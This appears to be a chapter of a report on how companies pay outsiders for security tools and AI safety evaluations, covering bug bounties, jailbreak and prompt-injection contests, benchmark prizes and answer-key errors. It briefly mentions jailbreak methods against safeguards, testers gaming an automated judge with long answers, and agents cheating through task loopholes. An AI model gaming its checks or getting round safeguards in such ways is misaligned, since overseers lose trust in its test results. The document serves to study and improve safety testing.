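Gray Swan's contest rules barred programs that generate attacks, but software companies have long paid outsiders for comparable tools. GitHub paid for small programs that search code for a whole class of flaw. Google pays people to connect open-source projects to a service that tests them continuously. Microsoft has offered large prizes for defences that stop many attacks at once, and for techniques that get round such defences. Each company had to judge what a tool was worth before knowing how many flaws it would find or prevent.

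### GitHub's bounty for queries

CodeQL searches code by meaning as well as by wording. A query might look for every place where unchecked user input can reach a database command. GitHub's research team, the Security Lab, began paying outsiders for such queries in 2019 through two programmes. All For One paid up to $6,000 for a query that detected a class of flaw. Bug Slayer paid up to $5,000 for using a new query to find at least four vulnerabilities and helping maintainers fix them.

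GitHub's *Bounties* required an All For One query to find at least one publicly catalogued vulnerability that no existing query detected. The vulnerability had to be in software that people used, but old releases counted, so an author could prove a query on a flaw that the maintainers had already fixed. The author could not tailor the query to that one flaw, however. Xavier René-Corail, who leads the Security Lab, adds that the query also had to detect the same pattern in several active projects. Those detections showed that the query could find more than the original flaw.

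GitHub also required queries to raise few false alarms, and it rejected those that an ordinary text search could replace. It set the reward by the complexity, severity and prevalence of the flaws, the reliability of the query and the quality of its documentation. FireBounty's *GitHub Security Lab* (2020), a directory entry with a later version of the rules, adds that GitHub rejected any query that scored very low on one of these factors, so a query that constantly raised false alarms would be rejected even if it found a dangerous flaw.

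GitHub's rule on duplicates is useful for AI contests, where changing a few words can make an old attack look new. GitHub treated two queries as duplicates if they found the same or nearly the same set of real flaws, even if their code looked very different. Only the first was eligible, unless GitHub rejected it for other reasons.

In the bounty's second year, GitHub turned Bug Slayer into a bonus on top of All For One. Only a query's author could now claim the bonus, and only for flaws that the query had found and maintainers had fixed. The bonus rose with the number and severity of the flaws, up to $7,800, the amount for eight critical ones. Authors could thus earn money for a query itself and more for using it. The cap limited what GitHub could owe for a query that found hundreds of flaws.

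### What GitHub got for its money

In the bounty's first year, GitHub paid about 20 bug hunters $100,000 for 55 contributions. That is about $1,800 per contribution, or seven days' work at the $250 a day used in earlier examples. For the bounty, Jonathan Leitschuh wrote a query to find projects that downloaded or uploaded software components over an insecure connection, then proposed more than 1,500 fixes to the affected projects. By December 2020, bounty queries were running on hundreds of thousands of open-source projects, according to GitHub (2020). René-Corail later counted 25 bounty queries in twelve months that had detected high- or critical-severity flaws.

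Authors submitted each bounty query to an experimental folder, where a security researcher and a CodeQL expert tested it, and often a second pair did too. The reviewers suggested improvements that could raise the reward. GitHub's engineers then kept working on the better queries and added only those with high precision to GitHub's default scanner, meaning nearly all their alerts were correct. The scanner shows its alerts to programmers while they are proposing a change, so a query that is often wrong wastes a lot of people's time.

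The $1,800 average therefore leaves out much of the cost, because GitHub's staff did the finishing and upkeep. GitHub also paid outsiders for some upkeep. According to René-Corail, anyone who found a pattern of false alarms and a way to remove it could earn a bounty. Under the later, less generous rules, such a change might be too simple to earn anything.

The number of people able to do this work stayed small. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / github/securitylab issues and pull requests* lists 55 bounty submissions from May 2023 onwards, and five accounts made 42 of them. One account made seven submissions, each for a different programming language, to find programs that a malicious compressed file can overwhelm. Each language needs its own query, so this was real work, but a buyer of AI tests would also have to decide whether to pay once or seven times for one idea. GitHub's later rules advised authors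 to submit related work together, because a narrow submission might not meet the prevalence criterion.

The programme has since closed, and GitHub's *Bounties* now carries only a notice that it is "no longer active", with no reason or date. The repository's history suggests it wound down from mid-2024. René-Corail filed a change called "BB sunset", presumably for "bug bounty", shortly after a submission dated 29 May 2024, and later deleted the submission forms. Hunters were still sending in queries at the time, so a lack of entries does not seem to explain the closure. Expert review may have taken too much work, since up to four people assessed each query and some discussions ran to 20 comments or more, but GitHub has not said so. GitHub may also have already had most of the queries it wanted.

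### Google's payments by milestone

Fuzzing feeds a program a continuous stream of random or slightly altered inputs to see whether anything breaks. It needs a fuzzer to generate the inputs, a harness (which Google calls a fuzz target) to pass them to a particular part of the program, and a sanitizer to detect errors that would otherwise go unnoticed, such as reading memory the program should not access.

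Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a free fuzzing service for important open-source projects, in 2016. Somebody still had to write a harness for each project, and many maintainers work in their spare time. Google (2017) therefore offered $1,000 for an initial integration and up to $20,000 for an "ideal" one. As Townsend explains in *Google Offers $20,000 to Join OSS-Fuzz Program*, the larger sum had four parts of up to $5,000 each:

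- The project had to keep the harness with its own code and build it with sanitizers.
- The harness had to be efficient and run more than 80% of the code.
- The project had to maintain the harness and use it for regression testing, with inputs that had caused crashes before and regularly updated collections of other inputs.
- Google could add a bonus for exceptional work.

The third part paid a project for arranging ongoing maintenance of its harness, which a bounty for individual bugs never does. A harness will eventually stop working if nobody updates it as the program changes.

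Google (2023) raised the maximum reward for one project to $30,000 and added rewards for improving the service as a whole. In October 2025, Google's *OSS-Fuzz Reward Program Rules* offered the following amounts.

| Contribution | Maximum reward | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Initial integration | $5,000 | A working harness in an important project's own code |
| Ideal integration | $15,000 | Further criteria for a complete integration |
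| More code tested | $5,000 per project | Up to $1,000 for each 10% increase in lines covered |
| Better coverage of the program's functions | $5,000 per project | Improvements in Google's analysis tool, FuzzIntrospector |
| New fuzzer | $11,337 | A significant improvement over existing fuzzers |
| New sanitizer | $11,337 | At least two real vulnerabilities found |
| Critical vulnerability found through an integration | $11,337 | A direct effect on a large number of users |

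The first four rows add up to the $30,000 maximum. A contributor can stop after any of them and keep the money, and someone else can continue the coverage work later. FuzzIntrospector makes that easier by showing which blocks of code the existing harnesses don't reach. Google can check most of these contributions using links to the code and its own coverage records.

Google applies a stricter check to new fuzzers. It runs FuzzBench, a free service that compares fuzzers on real open-source programs. Because anyone can tune a fuzzer to the public benchmarks, Google validates a claimed improvement on a separate, held-out set before paying. Contributors can still use the public benchmarks to measure their progress, but Google doesn't pay for the public score. They must also submit experiment reports and a paper describing their techniques.

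By February 2023 Google had paid more than $600,000 to more than 65 contributors, an average of about $9,000 each. By then OSS-Fuzz had helped fix more than 8,800 vulnerabilities and 28,000 other bugs across 850 projects. The payments come to about $68 per vulnerability, but the full cost was far higher because Google also paid for computers and engineers. The totals also don't show how many projects would have joined without a reward.

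In October 2026 Google suspended some of its open-source bug bounties because of the volume of automated reports. The suspension covers reports of flaws in Google's own open-source products. Neither *Google Has Shut Down Part of its Open Source Bounty Program* (Rudra, 2026) nor *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) mentions any change to the OSS-Fuzz rewards. Google pointed bug hunters instead to its Patch Rewards Program, under which it had started the OSS-Fuzz rewards and which pays only for patches that have stayed in a project for a month. Earlier in 2026 Google had also found an easy way to check other people's findings with existing harnesses. It began asking people who reported memory flaws in its most important projects either to reproduce them with one of these harnesses or to show that maintainers had already accepted a repair.

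According to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, the company has also extended this kind of payment to new plugins for OSV-SCALIBR, a tool that looks for vulnerabilities in the outside components a program depends on.

### Microsoft's prizes for whole classes of attack

Microsoft first tried a contest for defences, the BlueHat Prize. From August 2011 to April 2012, it accepted proposals for new ways to stop attackers exploiting flaws in how programs handle memory. It received 20 entries (Microsoft, 2012) and awarded $200,000 to Vasilis Pappas, a doctoral student, $50,000 to Ivan Fratric and $10,000 to Jared DeMott. All three had designed defences against the same popular attack technique.

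Impact counted for 40% of the score, practicality for 30% and robustness (how hard the defence would be to get round) for 30%. Katie Moussouris, then at Microsoft, gave a 5% increase in processing and memory use as an example of the most a defence should add. Inventors kept the rights to their work. Microsoft built Fratric's second-placed idea into its protection software first because it was the quickest to add. Fratric cautioned that this did not make it more effective than the others, Computerwoche reported.

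In 2013 Microsoft began paying for attacks on its general defences, or mitigations. One mitigation places programs at unpredictable memory addresses, so that an attacker who finds a flaw still struggles to use it. Microsoft (2013) asked for a detailed paper and a working demonstration against a real flaw. The technique had to be new and reliable, work on the latest version of Windows and apply to at least one whole class of memory flaw. A tester who also proposed a good defence could earn another $50,000, which Microsoft later raised to $100,000 to match the maximum for an attack, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Puts a Bigger Bounty on Bugs*.

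Microsoft paid its first $100,000 bounty to James Forshaw in October 2013 for a new attack technique. *Congratulations to James Forshaw Recipient of Our First $100,000 Bounty* (2013) explains that Microsoft pays much more for a new technique than for a single bug because the technique helps it defend against entire classes of attack. The top advertised tier for a single flaw in a preview version of Internet Explorer started at around $11,000. A Microsoft engineer had already found a variant of Forshaw's technique, but the company paid in full because Forshaw's report was very good and described further variants. Under a strict rule on duplicates, he might have received nothing, even though his work helped the company better understand that class of attack.

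Microsoft's later price list, in *Mitigation Bypass and Bounty for Defense Terms*, puts numbers on both breadth and quality.

| What the technique defeats | Maximum, high-quality report | Maximum, low-quality report |
|---|---|---|
| Current mitigations universally | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| The design of one mitigation | $45,000 | $20,000 |
| A mistake in how Microsoft built a mitigation | $15,000 | $5,000 |

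In Microsoft's bounty programme, a universal technique for bypassing defences could earn nearly seven times as much as one that exploited a single mistake. A good write-up at least doubled the maximum payment, whereas the quality bonus in OpenAI's 2026 security bounty adds only 15%. Microsoft also stopped paying for weaknesses in some defences. It excluded several ways of bypassing one of them, Control Flow Guard, then dropped it from the programme in June 2018. In July 2026 Microsoft was still telling researchers how to submit new bypasses.

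### AI counterparts

The software tools correspond to parts of an AI safety test, and a developer could buy each part separately.

| Software security | AI counterpart | Possible condition for payment |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzer, which generates inputs | Attack generator | Finds more distinct failures than existing generators on held-out models and tasks |
| Fuzzing harness, which connects inputs to a program | Test environment, such as a simulated inbox for an agent | Works with several models and gives each the same starting conditions |
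| Sanitizer or CodeQL query, which recognises a flaw | Automated judge | Agrees with human readers and detects real failures that existing judges miss |
| Saved inputs that once caused crashes | Regression test | Still detects the failure in the old version of the model |
| Technique that defeats a mitigation | Jailbreak method that defeats a type of safeguard | Comes with an explanation and works on questions its author has not seen |

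Buying the parts separately also makes it easier to see what has improved. If a tester submits a new generator and a new judge together, reported failures could rise because the attacks are better or because the judge counts more replies as failures. The buyer can run the new generator with the old judge, then run the new judge on replies that people have already labelled.

GitHub, Google and Microsoft all required proof on real flaws and something more general than one example. GitHub looked for the same pattern in several projects, and Google ran new fuzzers on benchmarks that the fuzzers' developers could not tune for. For the bookshop's assistant, a tester might have to reproduce one known leak of an ending and then find leaks in novels the shop had kept secret. The tester would also have to write instructions so that the shop's staff could maintain the test.

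Google's milestones would help with the risk that pushes testers towards single prompts. In an invented example, building a generator has two stages. The first takes five days and has a 60% chance of producing a family of working attacks. The second takes another 15 days and has a 50% chance of turning that family into a reliable generator. A tester who gives up if the first stage fails will work 14 days on average and has a 30% chance of completing the generator.

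| | One final payment | Two milestones |
|---|---|---|
| Payment after stage one | $0 | $2,083 |
| Payment after stage two | $11,667 | $7,500 |
| Tester's average income per day | $250 | $250 |
| Chance of earning nothing | 70% | 40% |
| Buyer's average cost | $3,500 | $3,500 |

The milestones cost the buyer nothing extra on average, and a tester who dislikes risk might accept less. The buyer will sometimes pay $2,083 and get no generator, but will still have a family of attacks that another tester can develop further. The arrangement works only if the first milestone is useful in itself. Otherwise testers could collect the first payment repeatedly and never attempt the second stage.

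### Coverage and mistaken judges

Google can pay for a 10% increase in coverage because a program has a definite number of lines and a tool can record which ones ran. Model behaviour has no agreed equivalent. The bookshop could list 20 novels and three kinds of puzzle and count how many of the 60 combinations a test includes, but customers will ask about other books in other ways. The percentage also depends on how the shop draws up the list, since splitting "puzzles" into crosswords, quizzes and riddles changes the score even though the test is the same.

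Even in software, coverage shows only that a test reached a line of code, and a flaw there may appear only with one particular input. GitHub's condition that a query must find a flaw existing queries miss is easier to apply to AI models, because it does not require a known total, as a coverage percentage does. An AI developer could run all its current tests on a model and pay for a new test according to the additional confirmed failures it finds. This would favour early contributors, who have more left to find, so the payment per new failure might have to rise as the collection of tests grows.

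Judging a language model's replies is harder than detecting memory errors in a program. A sanitizer applies a definite rule about what the program may do with memory, but a language model that judges replies has to interpret them. People can exploit the judge's biases, as testers did in Anthropic's first universal-jailbreak bounty when they gained points with long answers.

Small error rates matter a great deal when failures are rare. In Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection contest, about 3.2% of attempts succeeded. At that rate, a judge that catches 95% of real failures and wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies would give about 30 correct alerts and 48 false ones per 1,000 attempts. At the 0.5% success rate on Claude Opus 4.5, it would give about five correct alerts and 50 false ones. The judge's alerts therefore become less reliable as the model improves, and a tester paid per alert would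 earn most of the money from false alerts.

A buyer can limit this by having people read a random sample of the alerts from a strong model. If 90 of 100 are correct, the judge's true precision on such alerts is probably between about 83% and 94%. Precision does not measure how many failures the judge misses, however. GitHub usually accepted missing some flaws in return for fewer false alarms, which suits a tool that interrupts programmers all day. But a safety test that misses failures can make a bad repair look successful, so the buyer should also plant known failures among the replies and count how many the judge catches.

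Some AI failures can be checked more definitively. If an agent must not send an email, a program can check whether the simulated outbox contains one. Judges of written answers have no comparable record to check, so a buyer that paid only for what a program can verify would get few tests for dangerous advice or deception.

GitHub and Google mostly paid for tests of other people's software, and maintainers who had neither written the tool nor paid for it could confirm that a flaw was real. An AI developer that buys tests of its own model may lack this independent check, because it pays the tester and also decides whether the model has failed. Running the same test on models with downloadable weights would let outsiders check at least part of the result.

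## Paying people to write safety evaluations

Since 2022, several organisations have paid outsiders to write complete AI evaluations. Some paid by the hour, some gave prizes for finished work, and some bought questions one at a time. Some of the best records of these arrangements come from tests of mathematical and scientific ability. Those are not safety tests, but they stop being useful for the same reasons: models get too good for them, answers leak into training data, or the answer key turns out to be wrong.

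### Paying by the hour

In late 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute offered a bounty for tests of whether AI agents can carry out risky tasks on their own, such as copying themselves across the internet. Applicants first submitted a design, which a member of the technical staff reviewed. Those who passed received £2,000 for computing costs and then built the evaluation with feedback from the institute. For each successful task, the institute would pay £100 to £200 per hour of development, which it expected to total £3,000 to £15,000.

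METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, also set its prices by the hour, but it based them on how long a skilled professional would need to complete the task. It paid at least $300 for each of those hours, however long the author had taken to write the task. A task that would take a professional ten hours earned about $3,000. An author who spent 40 hours building it made about $75 an hour, and one who spent ten hours made about $300.

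The institute's formula covers the cost of careful work, but somebody has to judge whether all the hours were necessary. METR's formula rewards authors who build long tasks quickly, which is easiest to do by padding them. To limit padding, METR did not count time spent waiting for a computer, and it could pay less for untested steps and for repeats of a step. Tasks that were unusual, relevant to real threats and easy to run could earn a bonus of up to 50%.

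METR's payment for a task did not depend on whether any current model failed it, so task writers had no reason to hunt for one model's quirks. In its original call, METR asked for tasks that would take a professional more than two hours, and ideally some that would take more than 20. Long tasks leave models more room to improve before the test saturates, although the time a person needs is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for an AI.

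The main acceptance test was a trial run, which METR's *Quality Assurance* describes in detail. A person with the right skills, who had not written the task and had seen only its instructions, tried to complete it with the tools an AI agent would have. These runs can reveal missing files that make a task impossible, or loopholes that let an agent cheat. The author and the trial participant divided the bounty as they liked. At $100 an hour, a full trial of a ten-hour task would take $1,000 out of the author's $3,000. METR accepted cheaper evidence for some tasks, such as a homework assignment that the author had already completed, and let participants use hints on very long ones.

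METR paid out more than $100,000, which at the base rate would buy roughly 330 hours of tasks. It stopped taking submissions in November 2024, according to its *Introduction*. Its announcement, *Pausing the Bounty*, gave no reason and invited people to apply for contract work instead. Contracts may simply suit work that needs several rounds of correction. The AI Security Institute, which had taken advice from METR, was accepting designs in the same month and extended its deadline by two weeks because of high interest. Its bounty page lists no winners, so outsiders cannot tell how many tasks it bought or whether it still uses them.

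In July 2024, Anthropic invited outside organisations to apply for funding to develop evaluations, with terms that depended on the project. The programme is hard to compare with the others because it had no standard prices.

### Prizes for finished evaluations

SafeBench, a competition for safety benchmarks, offered three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Work overview*. The Center gave entrants eleven months, until February 2025. It received nearly 100 submissions, and eight won, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. The judges' criteria included how clearly an entry assessed safety.

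The prize money came to about $2,500 per submission, enough to pay for ten days' work at the $250 a day used in earlier examples. A good benchmark usually takes far longer, so the competition suited people who already had salaries and other reasons to do the work. One first-prize winner, AgentDojo, measures how useful and secure AI agents are when someone attacks them. Invariant Labs, which developed it with the Swiss university ETH Zurich, had released it in 2024 and presented it at a leading machine-learning conference before it won. Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize* describes another first-prize winner, Cybench, which came from a university team.

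A prize for finished safety tests probably pays for some research that would have happened anyway, but the judges could examine each test instead of guessing whether a proposal would succeed. AgentDojo has an advantage over a fixed list of prompts because other researchers can run new attacks in it.

The Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022 was a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Developers normally expect models to improve with size, so such a task might reveal a flaw in the training method. The contest offered $100,000 for the best entry, $20,000 each for up to five others and $5,000 each for up to ten more.

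Entrants to the contest described in *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) had to submit at least 300 examples, explain why their task mattered and show results on OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The organisers then ran each task on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, which entrants could not have used to select their examples. They also paid people to answer a random sample of at least 50 examples from each winning task. Without that check, someone could have swapped the answers to easy true-or-false questions and reported that better models scored worse.

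People agreed with the authors' answers on 98% to 100% of the sample, but a sample of 50 is small. Even if people agree with all 50 answers, the true error rate could be as high as 5.8% (with 95% confidence). Ruling out an error rate above 1% takes about 300 answers with no errors.

The contest drew 99 submissions over two rounds. First-round entrants received their results and reviewers' comments, and could improve their tasks for the second round. Eleven tasks won $5,000 prizes, one more than planned, but none won a larger prize. McKenzie and colleagues explain that no entry made a strong enough case that the failure would have serious consequences in real use. The organisers awarded about $55,000 of a possible $250,000. By keeping to the published standard, they avoided paying $100,000 for a failure that hadn't been shown to matter in practice, though people who noticed might doubt that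 the next contest's top prize will be awarded.

### Whether the winning tasks lasted

The Inverse Scaling Prize offers an unusually direct test of durability because Google soon tried all 11 winning tasks on a larger model. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) kept the original prompts and scoring but used PaLM, whose largest version took about five times as much computation to train as any model in the contest.

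Performance kept falling as the models grew on only four of the 11 tasks. On six others, it fell and then rose again in the largest model. On the last, a set of simple algebra questions, PaLM improved steadily with size. Four out of 11 is 36%, but with so few tasks the long-run share could plausibly be from about 11% to 69%. Wei and colleagues also tested only one new family of models.

They suggest that many of the tasks contained an easier task as a distraction. In one, the prompt asks for a number rounded to a given count of significant figures, and the wrong option is the same number rounded to that many decimal places. A small model can do neither, so it guesses. A medium-sized one rounds to decimal places and is consistently wrong, while a large enough one follows the instruction. The contest had therefore found failures typical of a certain stage of model development.

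Results on the remaining four tasks were also less stable than they first appeared. When Wei and colleagues put one worked example in the prompt, performance on three of them began to rise again in the largest model, and on the fourth it stayed flat. GPT-4 later did well on one of the four, which asks what new information would help explain someone's decision. Another tests a simple form of prompt injection, a weakness that developers are still struggling with in 2026.

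The claim that larger models do worse soon stopped being true, but some of the tests could still detect the underlying mistake. On several of the tasks where performance recovered, the largest version of PaLM still did no better than the smallest. On questions containing the word "not", even the best model did little better than chance.

The contest's rules did protect against overfitting to one company's product, since most of the winning patterns held in most of the model families available at the time. But the rules could not show whether those patterns would hold in future models. The number of examples in a task did not predict this either. The rounding task had 20,897, more than any other winner, and PaLM's largest version mostly recovered on it.

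### Questions that stump today's models

Other buyers have accepted a submission only if a current model failed it. The best-known example is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions on many subjects. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a $500,000 pool with 50 prizes of $5,000 and 500 of $500. People whose questions were accepted could also become co-authors of the paper. Under the Center for AI Safety's *Competition Terms*, the center's staff and staff from Scale AI, the sponsor, judged the questions.

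Leading models tried each question first, and only the questions they got wrong went to human reviewers. About 13,000 questions passed this first screen after some 70,000 attempts. Scale AI reported that the first public release had 3,000 questions, and the later version has 2,500. The prize pool averages $200 per question in the later version, though most accepted questions could not win a prize.

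Paying for an evaluation because current models fail it is like paying for a one-off jailbreak. The author earns the money by showing that particular models failed on a particular day, and gets nothing extra if next year's models fail too. As in attack contests, an author who can retry may also succeed by luck.

Soohak, a mathematics benchmark built for a South Korean government programme in 2025, paid more for harder questions. It had a pool of $260,000 and paid between $36 and $3,623 per accepted question, depending on which models failed it (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Soohak*). Questions that only small or medium-sized models failed went into an easier set, while those that every large open model on the panel failed could enter the harder "Challenge" set.

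The steep prices separated two kinds of work. The five most prolific contributors, all students, submitted 434 questions between them, mostly for the lowest level. The five highest earners, none of whom were in that group, were mainly university faculty writing for the Challenge set, and they shared $68,000. Contributors told the organisers that a Challenge question often took a day or more.

But Son and colleagues also report what they call an "incentive misalignment". Writing an original problem in the style of a mathematics contest took a long time, and models often solved it anyway, so contributors found it safer to build questions from obscure research papers. The organisers wanted difficult mathematics, but some of the questions they paid for were difficult because models had not read the material. Such questions can become easy quickly. Earlier in 2025, one contributor could turn a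 single paper into a hard question, but as models got better at searching, a good question increasingly required several.

Soohak's results also show that a question models fail on the day of submission may not stay hard. The Challenge set has 340 questions. The panel had failed to solve 228 of them, and the other 112 came from a separate bulk purchase with different rules. Son and colleagues later gave 11 models three tries at every question, and 216 of the 340 were solved by at least one model. Even if those 216 included all 112 bulk-purchased questions, at least 104 of the 228 that the panel had failed, or 46%, were solved. Some of the 11 models were more capable than the panel, while others had been on it and may have succeeded only because they had more tries.

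### Lessons from adversarial data collection

Before these benchmarks existed, researchers studied paying people to write examples that fool a model, a practice they call adversarial data collection. They mostly wanted the examples for training.

In *Adversarial NLI* (2020), Nie, Williams and colleagues asked people to write sentences that would mislead a model about whether one statement followed from another. Other people checked the answers. The team ran three rounds, each with a stronger model. Adding the new examples to ordinary training data produced models that did better on several existing tests, so the writers' findings applied beyond the models they had fooled. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the method into an online platform, where the target model can change as the field advances.

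A later experiment was less encouraging. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned people to write either questions that would fool a model or ordinary ones. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests, but worse on varied questions from other sources. Because the assignment was random, differences between the writers are unlikely to explain the result. Writers who try to fool a model concentrate on whatever that model does badly, so their questions can be a poor sample of what people actually ask.

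The two results are compatible because Nie and colleagues mixed their adversarial examples with ordinary ones. Neither study measured how long a test stays useful, but both suggest precautions. A buyer can change the target model between rounds and pay for some ordinary questions alongside the adversarial ones. The bookshop, for example, could also test its assistant on everyday requests about novels, in case the repair that blocks clever puzzles fails on plain questions.

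### What each form of payment encourages

| Programme | Payment | Main acceptance test | Entries and purchases | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute bounty | £2,000 for computing, then £3,000–15,000 per task | Staff review of the design, then of the finished task | No published figures | No published results |
| METR task bounty | $300 per hour a professional would need | Trial run by someone other than the author | Over $100,000 paid | Closed to new tasks since November 2024 |
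| SafeBench | Three prizes of $50,000, five of $20,000 | Panel of judges | Nearly 100 entries, 8 winners | Winners include AgentDojo and Cybench |
| Inverse Scaling Prize | Prizes of $5,000 to $100,000 | Private models and human answers | 99 entries, 11 winners | 4 of 11 patterns held in PaLM |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 550 prizes of $500 or $5,000, and authorship | Current models fail, then expert review | About 13,000 reviewed, 2,500 kept | Widely used in early 2026, with disputed answers |
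| Soohak | $36–3,623 per question, authorship, or both | Chosen models fail, then two reviewers | 1,141 questions, including the easier set | Private in May 2026, with release due late in the year |

Payment per accepted item gives authors a quick and fairly predictable income, but the buyer has to prevent padding. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a collection of exam questions in many languages, uses its price list to do this. The rate rises from 50 to 70 cents a question as contributors deliver more, up to 2,000 questions. Each thousand after that earns only $50, or 5 cents a question. Covering more than two subjects raises the total by 10%, compared with 5% for one or two. For 2,000 questions at the highest rate, covering more subjects earns an extra $70. That might persuade contributors to include another exam they already have, but it would hardly pay for finding a new one.

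Ranked prizes encourage ambition because the best entry can earn many times more than an adequate one. But they leave nearly all the risk with the entrants and reward whatever impresses the judges at the deadline. The institute's staged payments reduce that risk, since an applicant with a poor idea loses only the time spent on the design, but they require staff who can recognise a promising design before anyone has built it.

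Authorship costs the buyer almost nothing and matters most to academics, whom buyers of expert questions often need. Soohak offered its contributors money, authorship or both, while INCLUDE-2.0 makes its contributors choose between the two. Authorship gives someone a reason to submit one good question but little reason to submit a tenth, since the credit is much the same. It also gives each author some interest in the benchmark's reputation, though when a paper has hundreds of authors, a single wrong answer does little harm to anyone's reputation.

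Soohak's recruitment also suggests that buyers should not rely on an open call. The organisers had directly approached 72 of the 86 people whose questions the main programme accepted. The three highest earners among those who came through the public website made a combined $1,703.

### Wrong answer keys

Expert questions are hard to check for the same reason they are hard to answer. HLE's reviewers did not have to verify an answer fully if this would take more than five minutes. Phan and colleagues later estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers, and the organisers opened a bounty for reporting errors after the release. Son and colleagues cite an analysis in which the research organisation FutureHouse judged about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers likely to be wrong.

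Accepting only questions that models fail makes this problem worse. A model will nearly always "fail" a question with a wrong answer key, because to pass it would have to make the same mistake as the author. Suppose that 3% of the 70,000 attempted submissions to HLE had wrong keys and that all of those passed the filter. They would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers, or 16%. As models improve, fewer questions with correct keys pass the filter, so the share with wrong keys rises.

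*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rechecked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The team passed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. They recorded unclear wording, formatting mistakes and faulty explanations as well as wrong answers, so these counts do not mean that three quarters of the answers were wrong. On the revised benchmark, eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average. On questions where the problem or the answer had been wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points.

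Many wrong answer keys could explain these gains, but the procedure may also exaggerate them. The team used models' answers to flag suspect questions and propose corrections, so the corrections may lean towards what models tend to say, although experts made the final decisions. The team also works for Alibaba, which develops its own models and has an interest in how they score on such tests.

Errors in the answer key also hide saturation. If 15.4% of the key's answers are wrong, a model that always answers correctly will score only about 85%, and its developer may think it can still improve. A score well above 85% would be suspicious, because the model would have to reproduce the author's mistakes, probably because it had seen the key.

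One remedy is to accept questions that some models can solve. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a mathematics collection that accepted a question if at most three of five current models got it right. Soohak's bulk purchase went further and included only questions that at least one model had solved. The reviewers could then check whether the model and the author had reached the answer by the same reasoning. A question that some current models can solve will probably saturate sooner than one that none can, but the buyer has much better evidence that its answer is right.

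For the rest of Soohak, the reviewers compared models' solutions with the authors' and wrote to the author when a convincing solution differed. They corrected 87 submissions this way and excluded any whose author did not reply. An outside organisation then flagged about 5% of a random sample, including some items that were only ambiguous. The organisers also used 99 rejected questions that had contradictions or missing information to test whether models detect that a question has no proper answer. The best model did so about half the time.

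### Leaks and saturation

A test also loses value if its answers reach a model's training data, because the model can then repeat them without having the ability or good behaviour that the test should measure. The Inverse Scaling Prize published its winning tasks, which let Google run its check within months, but a newer model might do well on them because it was trained on the answers.

Authors can leak a test before the buyer receives it, for instance by trying it on a chatbot whose developer trains on conversations. METR told its authors to keep their files private and turn off chat history. Soohak's contributors had to use the organisers' own system, and at most two reviewers could see a question before its author agreed to include it. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), which tests models on ten research-level mathematics problems, accepted only problems whose proofs had never appeared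 in public. Authors could discuss them with an AI system only in a setting that stored no data.

HLE's organisers also kept a private set of questions. If a model does much better on the public questions than on equally difficult private ones, it has probably been exposed to some of the answers. The comparison works only if the organisers divide the questions at random.

Saturation is harder to prevent through acceptance rules because it depends on how fast models improve, but a buyer can still ask for a range of difficulty. GPT-5 scored 72% on Soohak's easier set and 26% on the Challenge set, so the easier set will stop distinguishing the leading models first but can still track smaller ones. METR's human-time measure allows a similar range for agents, since a task that takes a person 20 hours can have checkpoints along the way. If a safety test should reach zero failures after a repair,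 the buyer can ask for a harder version of the same attack to check whether the repair still holds.

### A sample acceptance checklist

A buyer could adapt the following conditions from these programmes. The numbers of runs and checks are suggestions, and a small purchase would need fewer.

| Condition for payment | How to check it | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| The author explains where the failure would matter | A specialist compares the explanation with real uses of the model | Curiosities that nobody needs to track |
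| Other people agree with the answers | Someone other than the author completes the task, or answers about 300 random items from a large set | Wrong keys, impossible tasks and loopholes |
| The scoring rule works | The buyer submits a wrong, a partly right and a correct answer to see whether each gets the expected score | Faulty scoring |
| Another solver has reached the author's answer | A person or model gives the same answer for sound reasons | Wrong keys that look like difficult questions |
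| The failure recurs | The buyer runs each item ten times on several models, including some the author could not try | Lucky failures and one model's quirks |
| The failure survives simple help | The buyer adds a worked example to the prompt and tries the largest model available | Failures that the next model will outgrow |
| The items differ in substance | Near-copies count once, and new topics earn more | Padding |
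| The test has harder levels | The author supplies tasks of different lengths, or stronger versions of an attack | Early saturation |
| The answers have never been public | The author signs a declaration, and the buyer searches for copies and keeps a random part secret | Leaks into training data |
| The author resolves disputed items | The buyer pays for an item only after the author has answered the reviewers' questions | Errors that surface after release |

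## Tying payment to how long a finding stays useful

A buyer who checks a test before paying can only predict how it will do on future models. All 11 winners of the Inverse Scaling Prize passed careful checks, but only four of the failures they described kept getting worse when Google tried a larger model. A buyer can reduce the guesswork by holding back part of the reward until newer models are released, then running the test on them.

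Parts of this idea have already been tried. Sellers of software exploits have accepted payment in instalments since at least 2013. Cryptocurrency organisations have rewarded useful work after the fact since 2021, and some deposit bounty money in advance. Paying the author of an AI safety test again at each later model release is still only a proposal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have announced no such scheme for their AI bounties.

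### A payment at each release

In the simplest version, the buyer pays a sum A on acceptance and a further sum B at each of the next n releases, as long as the test still meets a published standard. Payments stop the first time it falls short. If a test that has passed so far has a chance p of passing the next release, its author can expect

A + B(p + p² + … + pⁿ).

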